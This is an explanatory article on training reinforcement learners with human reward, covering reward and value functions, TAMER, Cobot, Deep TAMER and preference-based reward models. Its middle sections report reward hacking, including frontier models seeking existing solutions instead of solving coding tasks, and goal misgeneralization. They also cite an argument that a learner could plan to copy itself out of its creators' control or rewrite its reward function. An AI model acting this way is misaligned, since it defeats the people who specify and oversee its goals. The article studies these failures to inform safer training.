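# Using human reward signals, instead of a hand-designed reward, to train what an artificial learner wants

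## How rewards shape what a learner wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) learns by trial and error. The learner receives a numerical score (the reward) after it acts, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. The method has produced programs that beat champions at Go and simulated car racing, and developers now use it in the later stages of training language models.

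Programmers usually write a rule in advance that determines the learner's numerical reward, which is called a hand-designed reward. Alternatively, a person, the trainer, can watch the learner and judge its behaviour good or bad, and those judgments serve as the reward. The appeal of this approach is that nobody has to write down what motivates human beings. How well it can work depends on how a stream of numbers turns into something like a want.

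In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as something an observer can attribute to a system from outside. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well. In this sense, a robot wants a tidy room if it reliably makes rooms tidy, whether or not it has feelings.

### The reinforcement learning loop

A robot learning to tidy a room sees, through its camera, a sock on the floor and a basket in the corner. Its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does next, selects an action. Early in training, that action may be useless, such as driving into the wall. The reward function, the program that computes the reward, then returns a number, for example 1 when an object drops into the basket and 0 at every other moment. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy slightly, and the robot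 observes the room again. Training repeats this loop many thousands of times.

The learner's objective is a total over time. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual measure, the return, as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. The robot may therefore have to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

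Most of the robot's useful actions receive no reward. Picking up the sock and carrying it across the room both bring 0, and only dropping it brings a reward. Working out which earlier action or situation a reward belongs to is called credit assignment, and most solutions have the learner make its own forecast of future reward.

### Reward function and value function

That forecast is the value function, the learner's running estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. One standard way to learn it, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate by looking one step ahead:

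V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward received on the way there, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. On its first successful run, the robot drops the sock and receives 1, so the value of "holding the sock over the basket" rises to 0.5 and the other estimates stay at 0. On the second run, the step from "holding the sock across the room" to "over the basket" still brings no reward, but it leads to a situation valued at 0.5, so the value of the earlier situation rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. On the third run, the value of standing beside the sock starts to rise too. With enough runs, the three estimates settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the robot heads for socks even though picking one up has never brought a reward.

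A rise in predicted reward acts as a reward. Barto compares this to what psychologists call secondary reinforcement in animals, in which a stimulus that has often preceded food itself becomes rewarding.

The reward function and the value function are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses the word "critic" for both. Programmers or trainers determine the reward function, which scores what has happened. The learner builds the value function from past rewards to predict what will happen, and these predictions can be wrong. Together, the two functions make up the learner's motivational system.

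A learner that plans considers several courses of action before taking one. The reward function has not yet scored any of them, so the learner ranks them by estimated value. A program playing a short board game can instead search ahead to the final position and apply the rules, but a robot in a house can rarely predict far enough ahead to reach the payoff. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that the reward corrects the value function only after a plan has run, which is too late for some plans, such as copying the learner out of its creators' control or rewriting the reward function.

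Byrnes illustrates this division with the many people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The brain's reward function would return a high number if they took the drug, but their learned value function rates that plan as bad, so they never take it and never receive the reward. Some people also alter the reward itself. For example, a person with a drinking problem may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant.

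Byrnes counts refusing an addictive drug as a case of a learned goal departing from the reward behind it. A less dramatic reading is that an accurate forecast of lifetime reward might also favour refusing, because addiction damages health, finances and friendships. On either reading, the person refuses because of what they predict the drug would do. The person would consider this prudent, but a programmer who had written the reward function and expected it to govern behaviour would see a system working around its design.

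### Innate drives, learned wants and two kinds of motivation

In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes compares the reward function to innate drives. These make a brain find some things rewarding, such as eating when hungry, and others unpleasant, such as pain, without having to learn this. An essay in the magazine Asterisk adds warmth, play, exploration and social bonding to the list. Other wants, such as wanting a promotion or a particular brand of shoes, are learned during a lifetime and belong to the value function. People come to want such things because the things predict something that an innate drive already rewards.

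An animal's internal state also directly affects how strongly its innate drives motivate it. Barto recounts an experiment in which rats learned, while hungry, to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them when they were well fed, they ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that the food had become less satisfying.

For this reason Barto warns against picturing reward as something an animal receives from the outside world. A pat on the head or a word of praise is an outside event that triggers a reward signal in the animal's brain. Designers of an artificial learner have more freedom, since they can use a trainer's button press as the reward itself or as one input to a program that computes the reward.

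Psychologists also distinguish extrinsic motivation (acting for a prize, a grade, or a salary) from intrinsic motivation (acting because the activity is interesting or enjoyable in itself). The classic evidence for intrinsic motivation comes from experiments in which rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and rats crossed electrified grids to explore new spaces.

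Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that evolution built in rewards for curiosity and play, alongside the reward for eating, so these rewards don't have to be learned through an association with something like food. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little time to learn such an association. A learned reward also fades unless the original reward keeps following it, but exploration stays rewarding. On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, because eating and play both help survival, but play does so less directly and less certainly.

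To test the idea, Singh and colleagues used a computer to search a space of possible reward functions. They let simulated agents learn with each function in a range of environments, then scored the agents' whole lives on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. According to Barto's summary, a function that also rewards broadly useful behaviour, such as exploring, can yield fitter agents than one that rewards only what survival requires. The reward that trains best need not match the outcome its designer cares about, and this gap is also a source of many problems.

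### How hand-designed rewards go wrong

Programmers have found the same thing in practice. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) collects cases from well-known game-playing systems. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's team combined many signals from the game into one weighted reward. A version rewarded only for wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly. Sony's team first rewarded its Gran Turismo racing program for progress around the track. When the program was behind a fast opponent, it kept following because it could make progress without risking a collision, so the team had to add a reward for overtaking. Intermediate rewards speed up learning, but each one can also reward the wrong behavior.

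OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known failure, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the learner raced. The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

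The boat learned well from the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to an intermediate reward that changed which strategy was best. A known safeguard, which DeepMind calls potential-based reward, rewards each move by how much it increases some measure of progress and deducts reward for any decrease. A boat that goes in a circle then loses whatever reward it gained. Someone must still supply a sound measure of progress, which is easy on a racecourse but much harder in a kitchen.

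Getting high reward in a way that the people who set it up did not want is called reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Let r* be the true reward, which captures what people want, and r̂ the proxy used in training. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies where the first scores strictly higher than the second under r̂ but strictly lower under r*. In CoastRunners, the first policy is circling the lagoon and the second is finishing the race.

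The problem persists in learners more complex than those of 2016. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard programming tasks nearly every frontier model tested tried to find an existing solution instead of working one out. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a small text version of a boat race without explaining the aim. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. But Qwen also earned more of the visible reward, averaging 24.07 against 9.43. The two-square loop was therefore a poor strategy even by the faulty score, and was closer to getting stuck than to the original boat's cheating, which raised its score.

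### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

A learner can acquire the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a learner on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, as the researchers intended. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the learner generally ignored it and ran to the end as skillfully as before.

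The researchers then found that the value function's estimates were high at the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. The value function had learned to predict reward at the place where it used to arrive. When the researchers made the end wall passable, estimated value peaked just in front of the wall, but the learner ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the value function is an imperfect guide to what a learner will do, particularly one that, like this one, acts from a trained policy without planning ahead.

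Goal misgeneralization occurs when a learner acquires a goal that fits the rewards seen in training but departs from the intended goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues add that the learner must still be capable of the intended task, so a robot that simply freezes in an unfamiliar room does not count. In one of their examples, a learner had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the learner kept following it, even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving.

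We can tell the two failures apart by the reward the learner earns in the new situation. The boat scored higher than people did, while the CoinRun learner missed the coin and scored badly on the same reward function that had trained it. (Other writers call reward hacking "specification gaming" or "outer misalignment", and goal misgeneralization "inner misalignment".) Repairing the reward function would have helped the boat but not the CoinRun learner, which needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced its failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels.

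The order of training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most were trained first on one object and then on another. When the agents chose between objects they had not met together, their choices were consistent enough for a simple ranking to predict the preferred object about 90 percent of the time. After the second stage, the agents were still somewhat attracted to features that had been rewarded only in the first. These were small networks in toy mazes, but the result suggests that it is hard to infer a learner's goals from its latest reward function.

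A human trainer watching the original CoinRun levels would have rewarded every successful run, just as the game did, so the learner would have had no more reason to care about the coin. A trainer can more easily notice that a reward is wrong than that the learner has drawn the wrong lesson from correct rewards.

### The open choice

Singh, Lewis and Barto observe in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning theory does not specify the source or nature of rewards; any function that returns numbers will do. This gap is easy to overlook in games, which come with a score, but a living room or a hospital has none. Mathewson argues that in practice reward has always come from people, whether they coded a rule or gave their opinions, and expects that to continue.

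People can shape what a learner wants in different ways. A trainer can judge behaviour as it happens. Programmers can write a better reward rule, perhaps one modelled on innate human drives if researchers manage to reconstruct them. The reward can come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, with people adjusting the mixture. Or the learner can treat human reactions as evidence about what people want, rather than as the thing to maximise. OpenAI thought a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have been enough to stop the boat going in circles. Where should the reward come from for learners with broader tasks?

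## The case for letting a person supply the reward

The reward can come from a person who watches the learner and judges what it does. Most people can tell whether a robot has tidied a room well, but few could write a rule that correctly scores every possible state of the room. Safety is another reason to use human judgment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) warns that a slightly wrong goal function can lead to dangerous behaviour, and proposes removing the need for people to write goal functions.

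The argument has four premises:

1. People recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it.
2. A person's judgment of behaviour already draws on that person's drives and values.
3. A learner that trains on those judgments can acquire their content, even if nobody knows how the drives and values behind them work.
4. A trainer who keeps watching can correct the learner's mistakes as they appear.

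If all four hold, a person can give a learner good motives without anyone having to explain where human motives come from.

Recognising a good result can be easier than specifying one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor data, such as camera pixels, while anyone who eats eggs can judge the result by looking. Demonstrating the task is not always possible either, because a person cannot easily steer a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although they saw no clear way to write a reward for one. The training took about 900 judgments, in each of which a person picked the better of two short clips.

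The second premise is that such a judgment can reflect many motives, including some the trainer isn't aware of. A trainer who approves of a tidied room may be influenced by a dislike of dirt, a memory of tripping over a toy, and worry about a vase, without listing or even noticing these influences. Like the learner, the trainer has a motivational system, and pressing the button is one of the actions it produces.

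Supporters can point to image recognition to argue that a learner could acquire motives from a person's judgments. Leike, Krueger and colleagues observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that programs have learned from labelled examples to tell cats from dogs, although the visual difference is hard to define. They think it reasonable to expect that a program could learn what a user wants in the same way. Critics object that a learner might match a trainer's approvals without acquiring the motives behind them.

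Finally, programmers fix a hand-designed reward before training starts, whereas a trainer who saw the CoastRunners boat circling could have disapproved on the second lap. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected judgments throughout training, the learner could not go on exploiting weaknesses in the reward.

### Two kinds of reward predictor

Researchers can describe either the trainer or a program as a "reward predictor", and the two predict different things.

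*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) bases its method on the idea that people consider the long-term effects of behaviour when they evaluate it. A trainer can approve as soon as the tidying robot lifts a sock, because the trainer can predict that the sock will end up in the basket. The trainer's judgment then provides much of the prediction that the learner would otherwise need a value function to make.

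A program can in turn learn to predict the trainer's judgments. Christiano and colleagues used one because their learners required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically watch. They trained a neural network to predict which clips of the learner's behavior a person would prefer, and the learner took its reward from those predictions. They call the network a reward predictor, while other researchers call it a reward model.

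A learner with a reward model may depend on two forecasts, the trainer's forecast of how well an action will turn out and the model's forecast of the trainer's judgment. Either can be wrong. If the robot pushes all the toys under the sofa, the trainer may approve because the room looks tidy, and a perfect model of the trainer would also give a high score. If the trainer only judged the robot in daylight, the model may give absurd scores at night even though the trainer's judgment is sound. More judgments from the same trainer could fix the night-time scores, but they wouldn't correct the approval of the hidden toys unless the trainer looked under the sofa.

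### From Turing's child machine to Cobot

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that starts with much of its behaviour undecided and has two inputs for a teacher to use, one for pleasure and one for pain. When the machine meets a situation for which it has no instruction, it picks an action at random and records the choice provisionally. A pain signal cancels the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. The teacher can therefore train the machine by reacting to what it does, without writing the instructions.

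Two years later Turing proposed that researchers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing a more complicated one to simulate an adult's. Reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and punishment would make them less likely. This didn't assume that the machine felt anything. Turing also accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, for example, but a faulty traffic light could show both. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what happened inside it. Supporters of human reward also want the teacher to be able to do without a theory of what happens inside people.

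Turing pointed out that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of signals given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing each word, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a second channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. Turing had taught one learning machine a few things, but the method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

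The 900 choices between pairs of clips that taught the backflip carried at most 900 bits of information, about as much as a sentence of plain text. That was enough because the learner found movements by trial and error, and the person only had to choose between them. Reciting a poem is much harder to teach this way, because a pupil who guesses at random will almost never produce a line worth rewarding.

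In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett later took up the comparison with raising a child, noting that parents do not shut children in a library and hope they work out how to read. They count rewards from a tutor as one of nine teaching methods, which also include demonstration and explanation. They warn that a tutor's intermediate rewards can backfire just as a programmer's can. For example, a chess pupil who gets too much credit for capturing pieces may pass up a winning move.

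Animal training was another model. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe earlier projects that used clicker training, in which the trainer gives only positive signals, to teach tricks to robotic and simulated dogs. None of those projects measured performance against an explicit standard.

Cobot, a program in the online community LambdaMOO, gave the idea a much larger public trial. LambdaMOO was a text-based world of connected rooms where users chatted and typed verbs to act out gestures, such as comforting a friend. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people. At first it answered questions and reported statistics on who interacted with whom. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*, 2001) then wanted it to start conversations itself. They decided against writing rules for when each remark would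 be welcome, because such rules would be inaccurate and soon out of date.

Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced a sentiment and others joined in if they agreed. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Cobot also treated gestures users already made, such as hugging or spanking it, as weaker signals. The program credited each signal to Cobot's most recent action, and the learning algorithm passed some of that credit back to earlier actions.

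Isbell and colleagues gave Cobot a separate value function for each user and had it act on a mixture of the preferences of the users present. Users' tastes obviously differed, and the researchers did not want Cobot to use scarce data learning this. They also expected users to lose interest unless their training took effect quickly, which was easier with smaller, separate learning problems. Lastly, they feared that a few enthusiasts would otherwise decide how Cobot treated everyone.

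Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, while one, identified as User M, responded 594 times. For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing almost at random. But User M clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with a probability of 0.99. For User S, who responded 69 times, the probability of a comment on the mood of the room rose to 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards User M's tastes when User M entered the room and shifted back when User M left.

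Some of the learned preferences also depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, where the two were usually alone, and trained it to behave differently there. Nobody had written a rule for either case, though the researchers had chosen what Cobot could observe, including its location and recent roll calls.

The average reward fell over the five months, which by the usual measure looks like failure. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped responding. Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences, which fits the second explanation. But the first could produce the same decline, and the researchers acknowledged that boredom was hard to measure. Unlike a game score, which arrives whatever the player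 does, a person's feedback can stop, and the silence may mean contentment or indifference.

Cobot is good evidence that a learner can pick up a person's preferences from that person's reactions alone. It is weaker evidence about deeper motives, because users were choosing among nine actions that the researchers had already judged socially acceptable.

### Trainers without technical skill

Knox and Stone add the practical argument that most people cannot program, so when programmers write the reward, everyone else has to live with their choices. To give feedback, a person only has to watch, judge and send a signal, such as a button press or a spoken "good" or "bad". Knox and Stone therefore expect lay users to be able to teach the behaviour they prefer, and to change their minds later. In his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox counts a learning method as successful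 if maximising the objective it builds from human reward generally leads to the behaviour the trainer wants.

Giving feedback also takes less knowledge and skill than other ways of teaching. To give advice, a trainer has to know what went wrong, but people can often see that a performance was poor without being able to explain why. To give a demonstration, the trainer has to be able to do the task. Few people could fly a helicopter, even in a simulator, but many could tell a steady hover from a dangerous wobble. Knox and colleagues add that such a simple signal might suit people with disabilities who control a device through muscle or brain activity.

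Knox and colleagues ran a small test of personalisation on a robot called Nexi. It could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it sensed the distance and direction of an object that the trainer carried around. The trainer used a remote control with buttons for rewards of +1 and −1. The robot learned through TAMER, which predicts the trainer's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. Nexi learned five behaviours, including walking up to the object, stopping about two feet away as people do in conversation, and turning from side to side in a "tantrum" when the object was out of reach. The algorithm was the same for all five, and only the rewards and the way the trainer moved the object changed. The experiment shows how flexible human reward can be, but it doesn't show how well a novice would manage, because Knox, who had designed the method, did all the training.

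Other experiments did use novices. Knox and Stone report that lay users successfully trained learners in two simulated tasks. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues received only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. DeepMind (2017), which collaborated on that work, reported that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough.

Knox and Stone also wanted people involved to prevent damaging mistakes. A self-driving car should not have to hit a barrier many times before it learns to avoid one. A trainer who foresees the crash can signal disapproval while the car is still drifting towards the barrier.

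### Intentions that only the user knows

Leike and colleagues argue that for most useful work the reward can only come from a person. Success in running a business or answering someone's email depends on what the user intends, which the user may understand only implicitly. A reward function written in advance leaves out whatever the user did not think to mention. They therefore propose that a reward model should learn the user's intentions from the user's feedback, and that a separate learner should work out how to fulfil them.

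"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" bases its proposal on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, which the paper calls plausible because most people manage to learn what others want. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper concedes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. It argues that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because assessing an explanation usually takes less work than coming up with one.

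Leike and colleagues also offer a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. If there are any possible histories in which a learner behaves acceptably, for example without disabling its off switch or causing needless damage, then a function that gives reward only for those histories would make acceptable behaviour optimal. The proof is sound, but it leaves open whether a person's feedback could ever teach that function to a model. They acknowledge that success is not guaranteed. They also set aside the question of whose preferences a learner should follow when users disagree, a question Cobot's designers had to settle before their program could act.

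Supporters of human reward disagree about how much the person should have to foresee. Knox and Stone want the trainer to judge each action by its likely consequences, so that the learner does not have to work out which action deserves the credit. Leike and colleagues want the user to judge outcomes and leave credit assignment to the learner. They argue that a trainer who must know roughly the best way to do a task will rarely produce a learner much better than people at it. They mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended but that turned the game in its favour. A trainer who judged that move on sight would probably have punished it, while one who waited for the result would have approved. Waiting is safe in a game of Go, but waiting to see the outcome of a driving mistake may mean letting the car crash.

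## How a person's judgments become the learner's reward

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the method used to teach the robot Nexi its five behaviours. It relies on the trainer to consider the later consequences of the learner's actions. The method that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, which developers of language models later adopted, leaves this to the learner. Both methods fit a model to a person's judgments and then use the model's predictions in place of those judgments. They differ in what the person judges and in how the learner uses the predictions.

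### Predicting the trainer's next reward

TAMER assumes that the trainer's rewards follow some function H(s, a), the reward the trainer would give if the learner took action a in situation s. The trainer could not write this function down, so the learner builds an estimate of it, Ĥ, by supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. Each action is an example, and the trainer's reward for it is the label. The learner goes through the same steps for every action:

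1. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for each action open to it.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. The trainer watches and may send a positive or negative reward.
4. If a reward arrives, the learner subtracts its prediction from the reward and adjusts Ĥ to make this error smaller.

Knox and Stone first tried this on Tetris, in which a player fits falling pieces of four squares into a grid and completely filled rows disappear. Their learner chose where each piece would land. It described the board with 22 numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It predicted the trainer's reward by multiplying the change in each number by a weight and adding the results.

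Suppose every weight starts at 0, and the learner places a piece that creates one hole and makes the tallest column two rows taller. The trainer presses the key for −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by 0.1 × (−1) × the change in its number, so the hole weight becomes −0.1 and the column weight becomes −0.2. The learner now avoids both holes and tall columns, although the trainer may have minded only the hole. If the trainer later approves of a placement that adds height without leaving a hole, the column weight rises and the hole weight stays the same.

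The learner considers only the next reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the formula for the return. A learner that treated the ordinary Tetris score this way would do badly, because most placements clear no row and score nothing. The method relies on a trainer whose approval already takes later pieces into account. Knox and Stone (2009) argue that an accurate model of such a trainer determines the best action in every situation, so adding up later rewards would be wasted computation.

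TAMER doesn't adjust its model when no reward arrives, so silence, which was hard to interpret in Cobot's users, has no effect. Unlike most reinforcement learners, the learner also doesn't have to try random actions. A bad action keeps drawing negative rewards until its predicted reward falls below that of some alternative, which the learner then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

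Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so that a placement praised in the first game might receive no reward by the third. Their model therefore keeps adjusting to the newest rewards. It doesn't have to reproduce the size of the trainer's rewards, as long as it ranks the actions in the same order. Others interpret such changes in standards as a sign that feedback is information about the task rather than a reward.

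Nine people trained the Tetris learner. Five knew AI well and four had no background in computer science. By the third game, their learners cleared about 66 rows a game on average. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for methods that learn without a trainer:

| Method | Rows cleared in game 3 | Rows cleared at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
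| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was by far the quickest to become competent, but three of the other four methods eventually played much better. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the learner any further. Knox and Stone suspect that this limit came partly from the learning rule, which used a fixed step size, and partly from the weighted sum, which may be too simple to represent a trainer's judgment. The figure of three games also makes TAMER look slightly better than it should, since each trainer had two practice runs before the run that counted.

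The experimenters told the trainers to aim for as many rows per game as possible. The results therefore show that people can quickly convey a goal someone else has defined, but not whether a learner can pick up motives the trainer has never put into words.

### Matching a late button press to an action

The Tetris learner placed less than one piece a second, so a trainer could respond to each placement separately. Many tasks require faster actions. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The learner chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than a person can react, so it had already taken another action by the time the trainer pressed a key.

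Knox and Stone dealt with this by assuming a range of reaction delays and dividing the credit for each press among recent steps. A step's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If a step starts at time tₛ and ends at time tₑ, and the press comes at time t, then

weight = the probability that the reaction delay lies between t − tₑ and t − tₛ

For example, suppose that each step lasts half a second and that the trainer's reaction delay is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds. If the trainer presses the button at 2.0 seconds, they must have been reacting to something that happened between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds.

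| Step | Part of the step that the trainer could be judging | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 seconds | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 seconds | all of it | 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 seconds | 1.5 to 1.8 | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 1. The newest step gets less credit than the one before it because the trainer had no time to respond to its last 0.2 seconds. In the 2009 version of TAMER, the learner uses these weights to average its descriptions of the three steps, predicts a reward for the average, and corrects its model using the difference between this prediction and the trainer's reward.

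Any single press will credit some steps that had nothing to do with it. Over many presses these mistakes should largely cancel out, because the kind of action the trainer is judging repeatedly gets a high weight while the actions around it vary. They won't cancel out if the trainer's delays are consistently longer than those in the model. In this example, a person who takes two seconds to respond would always reward the wrong steps.

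Nineteen people trained the Mountain Car learner, with an assumed delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learned a value function from the task's own reward. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over 3 attempts and another over 20. On average, the human-trained learners outperformed the first version throughout and the second for the first five attempts, after which the second version about matched them.

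Results depended on the trainer. Learners taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, but four people are too few to be sure.

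### TAMER with a deep neural network

The original TAMER still relied on programmers to decide that the Tetris learner should count holes and column heights, and these choices limited what a trainer could teach it. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that worked directly from the screen of an Atari bowling game.

Each observation consisted of the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers, which is far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. Before anyone gave feedback, Warnell and colleagues trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers from which the screens could be reconstructed. The trainer then only had to teach a much smaller network, which predicted the reward for each action from those 100 numbers.

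They also made the learner reuse old feedback. It stored every signal with the steps the signal might apply to, and reused these stored signals every ten steps, while a new signal arrived only about every 25 steps. They assumed a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at roughly 20 steps a second, one signal could apply to any of about 76 steps, and each step received a weight of only about 0.013.

Nine people played two games of bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then each trained a new learner for 15 minutes. All nine learners at least matched their trainers' scores, and six did better. On average, the learners overtook the trainers after 7 minutes of training and a professional game tester after 15. Another five people who used the original TAMER on the same screens failed to teach it anything useful.

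Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms also made no progress in 15 minutes, and Warnell and colleagues note that such algorithms reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training. They think this was probably because the game's reward is sparse. The score changes only when the ball reaches the pins, whereas a trainer can approve as soon as the ball starts to curve the right way. This was one game with four possible actions, but it shows that people can train a learner to outperform them, even when the learner aims only for their immediate approval.

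### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues stopped asking people to react in real time. In their method, three processes run side by side:

1. The learner acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the learner's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip. The person can also call a tie or say that the clips can't be compared.
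3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip. Let R_A be the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The model then predicts how likely the person is to prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to work out scores from paired comparisons. If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Choosing B would be less likely, but not very surprising.

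The model is then trained to reduce its loss, a measure of error equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer.

| Person's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap between R_A and R_B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | −ln 0.73 = 0.31 | widens it, with a push of 0.27 |
| B is better | −ln 0.27 = 1.31 | narrows it, with a push of 0.73 |
| Tie | half of each = 0.81 | narrows it, with a push of 0.23 |

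An unexpected answer changes the model almost three times as much as an expected one. The system discards a pair of clips if the person can't compare them.

Only the gap between the sums matters. Sums of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so people's answers can't determine an absolute level of reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a standard average and spread before the learner used it. For the same reason, people don't have to decide whether a clip deserves a 6 or a 7. They only compare clips, which Christiano and colleagues found much easier for people to do consistently than scoring them. On the robotics tasks, a model that learned from comparisons also worked much better than one that learned from exact scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better.

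A comparison shows which clip a person prefers, but not which moment made it better. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a robot crouches, leaves the ground and rotates to one in which it crouches and falls over. Crouching appears in both, so it adds equally to both clips' reward totals and can't explain the choice. From hundreds of such pairs, the model can learn which moments tend to appear in the preferred clips. This is credit assignment again, but the model does it from recorded video, without having to guess anyone's reaction time.

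People also make mistakes. If R_A exceeded R_B by 10, the formula would give B almost no chance of being chosen, and one accidental click on B would produce a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted chance of either answer then never falls below 5 percent, which caps the loss at about 3.

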